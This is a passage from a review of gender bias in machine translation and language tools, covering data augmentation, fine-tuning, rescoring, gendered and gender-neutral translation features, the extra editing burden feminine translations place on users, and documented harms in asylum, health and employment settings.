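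Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use a dependency tree to find the other words:

1. A tagger and a parser analyse the sentence.
2. The program changes the gender label of "ingeniero" from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model works out which other labels have to change.
4. Another program produces the new forms, such as "experta" from "experto" and the label "feminine singular".

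The third step gives each possible sequence of labels m a probability based on the tree T and the part-of-speech tags p:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ Π φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

The product covers every link between a word i and its head j, where ℓ is the relation. The factor ψ, which the model learns from treebanks, is high when the two labels fit together. The factor φ equals α if a word keeps its old label and 1 if it doesn't, so the program changes as little as possible. Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7. A word with only one link therefore changes gender only if ψ is more than 2.7 times as high with the new gender as with the old one.

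They tested the program on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that they had converted by hand. About 90% of the Spanish word forms and 87% of the Hebrew ones were right, but the Spanish version missed about a quarter of the gender labels that should have changed, and the Hebrew version missed more than a third. Simple agreement rules written for each language missed about half or more. The program has particular trouble with "and". In "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("He is an engineer and a writer"), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because the tree doesn't show that both words refer to the same person.

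To test whether the new sentences reduced stereotyping, Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages. They compared the log-probabilities of phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" ("The good engineer"). Adding the new sentences reduced the difference for this pair from 3.7 to 2.0. If these are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase was about 40 times as probable as the feminine one before the change and about 7 times as probable after it. Across all phrases, stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. After training on text with only the gendered nouns swapped, the model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than "El ingeniero bueno".

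Zmigrod and colleagues didn't train a translation system. Doing so is harder because it requires swapping the gender of the same people in both halves of each sentence pair. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, by Saunders and Byrne, tests a shortcut. They swapped the gendered words in English sentences, translated the results with their own system, and trained the system further on both the new and the original pairs. Accuracy on WinoMT rose from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew.

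Further training on the original pairs alone worked about as well in Spanish (53.0%) and better in Hebrew (53.6%). The shortcut's weakness is probably that the biased system itself produces the new translations, so they repeat its errors.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences

Saunders and Byrne had more success with a very small set of correct sentences. They listed 194 occupations and wrote two sentences for each, such as "The trainer finished his work" and "The trainer finished her work". They translated these 388 sentences by machine, checked the translations by hand, and briefly continued training the finished system on them. The extra training took minutes on one graphics processor.

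The danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at what it learned earlier. All 388 sentences have nearly the same structure, and a model that fits them too closely translates other text less well. One remedy is to stop early. Another is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here θⱼᴮ is the value of parameter j before fine-tuning, and Fⱼ estimates how much the model's general translations depend on that parameter. The penalty for changing a parameter increases with Fⱼ. The weight λ sets the balance between correcting gender and preserving general translation quality.

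The table gives BLEU on general text and accuracy on WinoMT.

| Training | German: BLEU | German: accuracy | Spanish: BLEU | Spanish: accuracy | Hebrew: BLEU | Hebrew: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| 388 sentences, trained fully | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
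| 388 sentences with EWC | 42.2 | 74.2 | 27.2 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 65.2 |

Full training raised German accuracy by 25 points but lowered BLEU by 6.2 points, a serious loss. EWC kept more than half of the accuracy gain and lowered BLEU by half a point. A third remedy is to mix general text into the fine-tuning set. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that Costa-jussà and de Jorge did this with natural gender-balanced sentences.

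In another run, Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation that appears in WinoMT and substituted sentences about, for example, a tall man or a tall woman. Accuracy still rose to 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew, so the system had not simply memorised the feminine forms of the occupations in the test.

Every training sentence mentions only one person, so the system could learn to make everyone in a sentence feminine if it contains "her", instead of only the person "her" refers to. WinoMT can't detect this because it ignores the second person in each sentence. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, extended the test to check that person too. In one test sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". The pronoun stands for the developer, and nothing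 in the sentence shows the designer's gender. After fine-tuning, the second person's gender matched the pronoun 27 percentage points more often in German and 30 points more often in Spanish. It also matched more often than the gender of the person the pronoun referred to.

The English allows a feminine designer here, but the translation now wrongly bases the designer's gender on a pronoun that refers to someone else. Much of the large gain on WinoMT apparently came from this crude rule rather than from identifying more accurately who "she" refers to.

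### Tags for individual people

The speaker-gender tags described earlier apply to a whole sentence. Saunders and colleagues instead put a tag after the word for one person, so that "developer" has a feminine tag and "designer" has none. They fine-tuned the system on several kinds of tagged sentence and gave it the correct tag for the main person in each test sentence. The "spread" columns show the change, in percentage points, in how often the other person was given the main person's gender. A good method has high accuracy and a spread near zero.

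| Fine-tuning sentences | German: accuracy | German: spread | Spanish: accuracy | Spanish: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| One person, pronoun but no tag | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| One person, pronoun and tag | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| One person, tag but no pronoun | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
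| Two tagged nouns without a sentence | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

Attaching the tag to the right word didn't stop it from affecting the other person. Training on sentences with two people of different genders, such as a female trainer and a male choreographer who "finished the work", almost eliminated this effect in both languages. Compared with training on the one-person sentences, accuracy fell by a few points in German but rose in Spanish.

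Even when a tag in the input gave the person's correct gender, about one translation in five still had the wrong gender, because the system must also produce the right word form. General quality, measured by BLEU, stayed within 0.3 points of the original because the fine-tuned system could only change the gender of words in an existing translation.

In practice, a person or a program has to supply the tags. Saunders and colleagues also had a language model, RoBERTa, work out whom the pronoun referred to, and its tags matched the human ones in 84% of sentences. With these tags, the system trained on two-person sentences reached 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish, and the spread rose slightly, to 3.7 and 6.4 points. Each test sentence had a single pronoun, so automatic tags would probably be less reliable in ordinary text. The user has to supply the tag when a sentence contains no cue, because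 no program can determine the right one.

### Choosing among gendered versions of a translation

Rescoring avoids most of the damage from fine-tuning by separating general translation from the choice of gender. The original system translates the sentence. A program then lists other gendered forms of each word, and the fine-tuned system selects the version to which it assigns the highest probability.

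Each of the three words in "El nuevo enfermero" ("The new nurse") has two forms, which makes eight combinations. Only "El nuevo enfermero" and "La nueva enfermera" are grammatical. The program doesn't need to remove the other six, since the fine-tuned system should give them low probabilities.

In Saunders and Byrne's test, rescoring with the fully trained system reached 81.7% accuracy in German and lowered BLEU by 0.2 points, compared with 6.2 points when the same system translated on its own. The method also works on the output of commercial systems whose workings are secret. The table gives WinoMT accuracy before and after rescoring for translations that Stanovsky and colleagues collected in 2019.

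| System | German: before | German: after | Spanish: before | Spanish: after | Hebrew: before | Hebrew: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 59.4 | 80.0 | 53.1 | 68.9 | 53.7 | 64.6 |
| Microsoft | 74.1 | 82.0 | 47.3 | 65.8 | 48.1 | 63.9 |
| Amazon | 62.4 | 81.8 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 50.5 | 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 66.0 | 46.6 | 62.5 |

After rescoring, the four systems differed little in any language, so the remaining errors depended mostly on the rescoring. Rescoring can't correct a missing or mistranslated occupation, because it only offers other forms of the words already in the translation. It also requires a second model, and it does not prevent one person's gender from spreading to another, since Saunders and colleagues used rescoring in all the tests that revealed this problem.

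### Showing both translations

All these methods aim at a single correct translation, but the Turkish "O bir doktor" can mean either "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor". *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) reports that the service had always given one translation, even when both a feminine and a masculine form were possible. In December 2018 it began to show both forms for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English.

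*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes how the system offers both feminine and masculine translations. For single words, this only required adding gender information to a dictionary. Turkish sentences require three steps. First, a classifier decides whether the sentence leaves a person's gender open, which Google estimated was true of about 10% of Turkish queries. A list of pronouns would miss sentences such as "Biliyor mu?", which contains no pronoun but can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Next, the system translates the sentence three times, with a feminine tag, a masculine tag and no tag. Finally, it checks that the feminine and masculine translations differ only in gender. If they don't, the user sees only the untagged translation.

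The tagged system produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the final check rejected many pairs. If one version had "really" and the other "actually", the user saw neither translation. The feature appeared for only about 60% of the sentences that qualified, or roughly 6% of all Turkish queries. Translating the sentence separately for each gender makes such differences more likely, because the system is trained on different sentences about women and men. Vanmassenhove and colleagues had the same problem with speaker tags, which changed the choice of synonyms.

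*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a design that translates only once. If it translates a gender-neutral phrase as "She is a doctor", a second model rewrites this as "He is a doctor", and the system checks that nothing else has changed. This works better because the second version starts from the first.

To train the rewriting model, Google swapped pronouns in ordinary English text. Swapping "her" is ambiguous because it can correspond to "him" or "his". A parser could tell the two apart, but it would need a treebank for each language. Google instead used a language model, which learns from unlabelled text.

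Google measured the improvement as

bias reduction = 1 − (new bias rate / old bias rate),

where the bias rate is the share of translations that choose a gender the source doesn't specify. For Turkish, the reduction was 60% with the first design and 95% with the second. It was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, which Google added at the same time. When the feature showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Johnson gives no score for general quality, but the initial translation stays as it was, so any harm should be limited to sentences for which the feature wrongly offers a second gender.

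Changing the gender in a Spanish translation means changing articles, nouns and adjectives as well as pronouns, while in English it mostly means changing pronouns. Google extended its older three-step design for English-to-Spanish translation, and Microsoft chose rewriting for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes a coreference program that looks for people whose gender the source sentence leaves unspecified. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", it should find that the lawyer is a woman and that only the driver needs both masculine and feminine forms. Another program then lists possible rewrites and uses dependency relations to discard those with faulty agreement, and the translation model scores the rest.

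This makes Bing an exception to the rule that parsers don't affect neural translation. If a parser attached "nueva" to the wrong noun, the program might discard a correct alternative or keep a faulty one. If the parser were less accurate on some kinds of text, Bing would also offer worse alternatives there, although Microsoft has published no figures on this.

In a March 2023 example from Microsoft's *Bing Search*, "our lawyer's opinion" produces two Spanish sentences, one with "abogada", labelled feminine, and one with "abogado", labelled masculine. Two versions are easy to show, but a sentence with n people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ versions, or 16 for four people. Showing alternatives also requires a user to choose between them, which is impractical for every sentence of an automatically translated website.

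### Gender settings and prompts in 2026

Google Translate still shows both feminine and masculine forms only in some cases. According to Google's help page, the feature covers single words in several languages, but short phrases and sentences in fewer. The labels appear in alphabetical order, which puts "feminine" before "masculine" in English. When the service has only one version, it may display a message that gender-specific translations are limited. In 2018 Johnson wrote that Google also planned to address non-binary gender, but the help page describes only feminine and masculine translations.

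Sheets (2026) announced in February that Google Translate would use Gemini to suggest alternative wordings, with an "understand" button for an explanation and an "ask" button for further questions. Google presents the feature as help with tone and idioms. Users could presumably ask about gender too, but they would first have to notice that the translation specifies a gender that the source does not.

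Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) made a gender setting generally available to developers in June. The setting works only for translation by large language models, not for the service's ordinary neural translation.

Microsoft's *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, the documentation for an earlier test version, lists "female", "male" and "neutral" as the setting's values. For "Doctor is available next Monday", "female" should produce "La médica" and "male" should produce "El médico". A requested gender overrides the gender in the source, so with the setting on "female", even "The doctor finished his shift" should have a female doctor in Spanish.

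A gender override is useful when the user knows a person's gender and the sentence doesn't indicate it, but applying one setting to a whole document is risky. Each translation accepts only one gender value, so a developer can't request a female doctor and a male nurse in the same sentence. Sentence-level tags have the same limitation, which makes them unsuitable for texts about several people.

If the source gives no gender and the developer requests none, the translation should be gender-neutral, or use a randomly chosen gender when the target language has no neutral term. Random choices would at least avoid a masculine default across many sentences. The documentation gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether the choices are random. There is reason to doubt it, because masculine forms greatly outnumbered feminine ones in earlier tests of language models.

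Because the setting requires a language model, developers pay for the model's instructions as well as the text. In Microsoft's example, the instructions add 12 tokens, or word pieces, to a 14-token source text, whether or not the developer sets a gender. Requesting both a feminine and a masculine version doubles the total charge.

Developers can also write the gender request themselves. In Merx and colleagues' test, stating the person's gender made Gemma more accurate but did not guarantee the requested gender. Xu and colleagues found that language models rarely offer both gendered forms without such a request.

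### Translating without marking gender

A third way to handle an ambiguous sentence is gender-neutral translation. The system should use neutral wording when the source leaves a person's gender open, but keep "he" or "she" when the source specifies it. For example, "Pensioners are in favour" can be translated into Italian with "I pensionati", which uses the masculine for everyone, or with "Le persone pensionate" ("retired people"), which is neutral because "persone" is grammatically feminine whatever the people's gender.

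GeNTE tests gender-neutral translation from English into Italian. It contains 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament, half mentioning people whose gender is unknown and half mentioning people whose gender is clear. Each sentence has an ordinary translation and a neutral one by a professional. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) explains that the sentences come from formal institutional text because neutral wording is most accepted there. According to *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), the test includes only mentions of people for which a neutral translation is feasible, and the translators tried to preserve the meaning and keep the text fluent. Results on GeNTE may therefore overstate how well systems would do on novels, chats or other informal text.

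*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* extends the test to Spanish, German and Greek under the name mGeNTE, with 1,500 sentences per language. The researchers gave five open-weight language models a description of the task and four worked examples. Each model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The researchers also varied whether the prompt described the model as a specialist in gender-neutral language and whether the prompt included guidelines, such as using collective nouns and avoiding double forms.

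The models were good at labelling the sentences and at translating the gendered ones. They were much worse at producing neutral translations, especially in Greek and Italian. They often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then translated it with a masculine or feminine form. Agreement between a "neutral" label and the translation was generally poor and often below chance, except for Qwen 2.5 72B in Spanish and German and Phi 4 14B in German.

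The prompt made a large difference. The models did best when it included both the specialist role and the guidelines, and worst when it included neither. Larger models benefited most from these additions. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models. Qwen was the most accurate overall and did comparatively well with every version of the prompt.

To find out why labels and translations disagreed, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The label depended mainly on the task description, while neutral translations depended more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations in the worked examples. The label "neutral" contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations, so it had little influence on which one Qwen produced. This suggests that developers should focus on providing good examples of neutral wording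 instead of telling the model when to use it.

Qwen also seemed to treat a sentence as gendered if it contained a word such as "he" or "her", and as neutral otherwise. That rule works in mGeNTE because the researchers edited sentences in which different people needed different genders. It would fail for "The lawyer met her driver", where the lawyer should be feminine and the driver neutral. The test therefore can't show whether a model applies neutral wording to the right person.

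Any loss of general quality is also hard to judge. The translations scored about 0.95 on the metric xCOMET in Spanish, German and Italian, but 0.83 in Greek. These scores are high, but there is no comparison with the same models' ordinary translations, and Zaranis and colleagues found that such metrics tend to give gendered wording higher scores.

Another option is to neutralise a translation afterwards. In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a program that rewrites French masculine generics with collective nouns, as one might replace "les soldats" ("the soldiers") with "l'armée" ("the army"). Hand-written rules did about as well as the language model Claude 3 Opus when the model received the program's dictionary. A large model may therefore be unnecessary for a well-defined rewriting task.

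### The case for and against neutral wording

Neutral wording such as "le persone pensionate" doesn't require guessing anyone's gender, so it doesn't misgender anyone, including non-binary people, whom a choice between feminine and masculine leaves out. If readers take the masculine "i pensionati" to mean men, the neutral wording is also closer to the English "pensioners". Unlike a pair of alternative translations, it doesn't leave the user to choose, which suits websites and official documents that need a finished text.

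Neutral wording can be longer or sound unnatural. German "die Menschen in Rente" ("people in retirement") has four words where "die Rentner" has two. The extra words make little difference in one sentence but could become tiresome in a long text about pensioners.

Neutral wording can also change the meaning. In mGeNTE, the neutral Spanish version of "Pensioners are in favour" begins "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This claim is weaker because it would be true even if most pensioners were against. A professional translator wrote it, so human translators can introduce this problem too. Collective nouns have a similar problem, because an army can support a policy that its soldiers oppose.

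There is rarely one obvious way to make a sentence gender-neutral. When three professionals neutralised the same 200 sentences, all three produced the same wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. This variety makes gender-neutral translation harder to test with metrics that compare each output with a single human translation.

Some readers may also object that the masculine is the normal form for mixed groups. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, most of the gendered words in the ordinary translations of ambiguous sentences were masculine forms of this kind, so the Parliament's translators had followed that convention. But the Parliament's guidelines now endorse neutral language. A translation system that used it by default would follow those guidelines but might surprise readers of other kinds of text.

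Saunders and colleagues point out that avoiding gender through passive or reflexive grammar can itself invalidate someone's identity. A non-binary trainer may prefer a new ending, such as Spanish "-e", to a sentence that no longer mentions a trainer. To test whether a system could learn such forms, they fine-tuned one with artificial neutral articles and endings, which a developer could later replace with real ones. The best Spanish version used the neutral form correctly for 56.5% of people, and the best German version did so for 27.3%. Most of these neutral occupation words were missing from the training data, so more examples would probably help.

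Neutral wording is most convincing for groups and for unidentified people in formal text, as long as it doesn't change the claim. When the text refers to a particular doctor whose gender or preferred form the user knows, it is better to ask the user for that form, because a neutral translation would leave out information the user could have supplied.

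## What the errors do to users and to later processing

When a woman has her biography machine-translated from English into Italian, the system may describe her as a man. She then has to notice the error and correct every article, noun and adjective with the wrong gender. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues measured how much extra work this takes. Earlier research had paid little attention to users. Savoldi and colleagues found 105 papers on gender in machine translation in the field's main archive. Of these, 24 involved people in assessing bias, and 18 of those had them judge a system's output.

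### The extra work of feminine translations

In six experiments, 88 people corrected Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German. Fourteen were Italian high-school students and the rest were professional translators. Each experiment used 250 translations of English sentences. Two people separately edited each translation, one to make it refer to a woman and the other to make it refer to a man. Everyone edited equal numbers of feminine and masculine versions, so a slow editor added to the total editing time for both versions.

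The table's "clear" sentences contain a word that shows the gender, such as "she". The "open" sentences, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor", give no cue. Both kinds come from *MT-GenEval*. The "first-person" sentences come from the TED talks in MuST-SHE, without the speaker's voice. All differences between the feminine and masculine versions were statistically significant.

| Editors | Language | Sentences | Time: feminine | Time: masculine | Edits per 100 words: feminine | Edits per 100 words: masculine |
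|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Italian | Clear | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Professionals | Italian | First-person | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Professionals | Italian | Open | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Professionals | Spanish | Open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Professionals | German | Open | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Students | Italian | Open | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

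On average, editors spent about 35 seconds per sentence on the feminine versions and 16 seconds on the masculine ones. The feminine versions needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's introduction says four times, which doesn't match its averages.)

The gap was smallest when the English showed the gender, but even then the editors changed 142 of the 250 translations for the feminine version and only 83 for the masculine one. When the English gave no cue to the gender the user wanted, the gap reflects Google Translate's masculine default. A system that used each gender half the time would divide the editing more evenly between women and men, but would not necessarily reduce the total. Showing both versions would reduce it, but Google Translate does this only for some sentences.

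The recorded times probably exaggerate the gap. Sentences that an editor left unchanged counted as zero seconds, although the editor still had to read them. On average, editors left 186 masculine versions unchanged but only 29 feminine ones. If checking an unchanged sentence took 10 seconds, the average totals would be about 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine ones, so the feminine versions would take 1.5 times as long rather than the recorded 2.2 times.

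Savoldi and colleagues also report that students needed 330% more time for the feminine versions than for the masculine ones, while professionals working on the same kind of sentence needed 178% more. The difference in minutes was almost the same for both groups, at 98 for the students and 101 for the professionals. The students' percentage is higher because they corrected little besides gender and so spent only half as long as the professionals on the masculine versions.

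Savoldi and colleagues estimated the cost using two common ways of paying for the professionals' work in Italian, both based on a full translation price of €0.09 per word. In one, the customer pays 35% of that price if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between 10 and 20. The feminine versions needed an average of 10.92 edits per 100 words and the masculine ones 4.60, so a 5,629-word text would cost €202.63 in the feminine version and €177.30 in the masculine one.

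This 14% difference depends on where the price bands begin, because 10.92 is just inside the higher band. If the translator billed each kind of sentence separately, the clear and first-person sentences would cost the same in both genders, and only the open ones would cost more in the feminine.

The other method is to charge a fixed price per word. The customer pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator isn't paid for the extra work. Based on the recorded times, the translator would earn about €65 an hour for feminine versions and €116 for masculine ones.

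Automatic scores correlated only weakly with editing effort. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gap between the feminine and masculine BLEU scores with the gap in editing. The correlation was −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time, so the BLEU gap accounted for less than 4% of the variation in either. The correlation was even weaker for the neural metric COMET. Such scores might still rank systems correctly by the editing they require, since BLEU is unreliable for single sentences and the study tested only one translation system. But a gap in BLEU can't be converted into editing time or money.

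The study did not include large language models. The newer ones that follow pronouns almost perfectly would probably reduce the extra work for sentences that make a person's gender clear. They would help less with sentences that leave it open, where they still default to the masculine. A user can ask them for feminine forms but, as Savoldi and colleagues point out, has to know about the problem first.

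### Burden, unequal service and wrong description

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and sorted the harms into two main groups. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

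The extra editing work is hard to classify as either an allocational or a representational harm. Savoldi and colleagues call it allocational because women get less benefit from the same resource, but Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in a system's performance as representational. Describing what happens to the people involved is clearer than choosing between the two labels.

Suppose a machine translation system uses masculine forms when it translates a female surgeon's biography into Italian. The surgeon or a translator, who may be of any gender, then has the extra work of correcting it. The system also serves her less well than a male colleague, who can use his translation almost unchanged. If nobody corrects the text, readers will take her for a man. A system that offers only masculine and feminine forms may be unable to describe a non-binary surgeon correctly at all.

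A translation error can seriously misdescribe someone even if nobody spends much time correcting it. A surgeon who can't read Italian spends no time on corrections and publishes a translation with the wrong gender. The editors in the experiment knew which gender they needed and had instructions to check it. Their correction time is therefore little evidence of how errors affect users who can't check the translation and may depend on it most.

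Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers often justified their work by citing harms they did not study. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers on stereotypes mentioned possible effects on job applicant screening but did not test for them. Others gave no ethical reason. Saunders and Byrne's paper on fine-tuning, for example, presents gender bias as a source of translation errors.

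Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter even if nobody loses a job or a loan, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. On this view, a system that translates female doctors as men does harm whether or not anyone can trace a further consequence. Many readers understand a masculine plural such as "i medici" ("the doctors") as including women, which is a reasonable defence of some translations about groups, but not of a masculine translation about a particular woman.

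### Cases in asylum, health care and employment

Few documented cases connect a wrongly gendered translation to a concrete loss, and the clearest one apparently involved a human translator. In *Singh v. Sessions* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reviewed the asylum claim of Satnam Singh, an Indian citizen who had testified in Punjabi. The English transcript sometimes called Singh's doctor "he", although other evidence showed the doctor was a woman. The immigration judge treated this as an inconsistency and also thought Singh had described two different doctors. The judge counted both points against Singh's credibility and denied the claim.

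The appeals court found that Singh had repeatedly described the doctor as female and that the translator had probably introduced the error. It sent the case back for a new decision. Punjabi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a machine could easily make the same mistake.

No case involving machine translation appears to be as well documented. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has an entry on Google Translate's stereotyped pronouns for occupations, but the entry describes a pattern in the output and lists the severity as "negligible". AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* reports an experiment with Google Translate, and its results may not reflect how the service translates web pages or longer texts.

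The closest case involving machine translation concerns "I" and "we" rather than gender. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), a US court rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's asylum claim because her interviews and written application didn't match. She had said that she experienced an event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. A translation tool had reportedly changed "I" to "we", though the AI Incident Database records this only as the alleged cause. The case shows that an asylum decision can depend on one pronoun.

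Translators quoted in Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* also complain of mixed-up pronouns but don't say whether gender was involved. One estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. An interview gives an applicant some chance to correct such mistakes. Giustini, in *Women’s challenges and gender inequality implications*, discusses concerns about the UK Home Office's use of questionnaires and machine translation instead of interpreted interviews for some nationalities.

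Machine translation is common in health care. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* (van Kolfschooten, Goosen and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch finding that 79% of migrants use Google Translate in medical settings, and a survey in which 76% of 46 British clinicians used online translation with patients. The paper warns that a system might translate a Turkish woman's heart symptoms in a way that suggests an emotional cause. This example is hypothetical, and the system would have to change the description of the symptoms, which is a different error from choosing the wrong pronoun.

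*Neural machine translation of clinical text* lists gender errors among the most frequent errors in a sample of medical translations between English and Spanish. Whether they affect treatment is less clear. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), translators checked 148 sections of hospital instructions per language for errors that could affect a patient's care. In Spanish, they found such errors in 7% of sections for both AI and professional translations. In Somali, they found them in 92% of sections translated by AI and 13% of those translated by professionals.

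Spanish marks gender extensively, so the AI translations would probably have done worse in Spanish if wrong gender endings often endangered patients. But instructions mostly tell the patient what to do, and a patient's history or a referral letter may depend more on who is male or female.

The evidence on employment is about the wording of job advertisements. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) used data from the German recruitment site StepStone and found that some gender-sensitive job titles were associated with a higher share of views by women. The association varied with the form used and may partly reflect differences between the jobs or employers.

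Masculine-only job titles can also have legal consequences. The employment-law network Ius Laboris describes a German case in which an employer had to pay compensation for sex discrimination. Part of the evidence was that the job advertisement gave titles such as "plant mechanic" only in the masculine. Machine translation could produce the same wording in an employer's advertisements, though the account does not indicate that the German case involved translation.

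The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare. People who rely on a translation often can't read it, and someone who loses a job or a claim may never learn that a wrong pronoun played a part. Even if they find out, the translation is usually one of several reasons for the decision.

### From a wrong tag to a wrong conclusion

Singh's judge saw "he" and "she" in the transcript and concluded that there were two doctors. A program that extracts facts from translated text could make the same mistake, or it could list a female doctor as a man. The resulting database would not show that the gender came from the translation system. Developers may also train later systems on translated text, and quality scores that favour masculine forms can influence which translations they keep.

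Errors by taggers and parsers are harder to link to harm to a particular person. Go and Falenska write that it is difficult to identify immediate, concrete harms from a parser that is less accurate for one gender. They suggest that such a parser could affect authorship profiling, in which a program infers a writer's characteristics partly from the syntactic trees of their text. If the parser made more mistakes on women's sentences, the profiler might misjudge women more often. But a better parser could make profiling more accurate, which the people being profiled might not want.

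A small gap in parsing can grow in later steps. To extract who called whom, a program needs the correct links for both the subject and the object. In the English re-run by Go and Falenska, the parser trained on mixed text had a LAS of 85.1 on women's sentences and 83.7 on men's. If errors on the two links are independent, the program gets both right about 72% of the time in women's sentences and 70% in men's. The gap grows from 1.4 points to about 2.4, which is still small. It favours women and probably comes largely from the length of the men's sentences.

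Parser errors could matter more in research on language, where researchers can mistake them for findings. Suppose women and men both use 100 clauses with "although" per 10,000 sentences, but a parser finds 90% of the men's and only 80% of the women's. A linguist who relied on the parser would wrongly report that men use such clauses more often. Hand-checking a sample of each group's sentences would reveal the problem, which a high overall score for the parser can hide.

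The evidence is firmer for errors on particular words. Wrong tags for Swedish "hen" led a parser to choose wrong relations, and repairing the tagger improved the parser's output without any retraining. In Grouin's tests on French, several programs missed an organisation whose name had an inclusive spelling. Both results concern the people or groups in a text, whereas Go and Falenska wrote about the gender of its author. These results make the general worry about later processing more plausible, but they don't show that a parser disadvantages female writers.

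Researchers have also studied these tools relatively little. Of the 146 papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, only five covered tagging or parsing, while 54 covered numerical representations of words. The criticism that researchers often assume later effects without measuring them applies here too.

### Gender-fair German and text classifiers

A classifier that assigns a label such as "toxic" to a whole text may not use a tagger at all, but it can still react to unfamiliar word forms. Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Lou Dataset*, tested this with 600 German texts, mostly from social media and political debate. Each contained at least one gendered word for a person. They rewrote every text in six ways. For example, the masculine "Ärzte" ("doctors") can become:

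- "Ärztinnen und Ärzte", which names women and men
- "Ärzt\*innen", "Ärzt:innen" or "Ärzt_innen", which are meant to include every gender
- a neutral phrase based on "ärztliche Fachperson" ("medical professional")

The sixth method, De-e, is a proposed grammatical system with new articles, pronouns and endings, in which "der Arzt" ("the doctor") becomes "de Arzte".

Sixteen language models then classified the original and rewritten texts in seven tasks, including detecting hate speech and deciding whether a writer was for or against a policy. Ten of the models had learned each task from examples in ordinary German. The other six, among them GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, received only instructions.

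The rewriting changed 4.6% of the predicted labels on average and at most 10.9%, for detecting toxic comments rewritten with a colon. Professional proofreaders had checked the texts, and the researchers found that the correct labels had not changed. At the average rate, a platform that classified 10,000 such comments would label about 460 of them differently because of how their authors referred to people.

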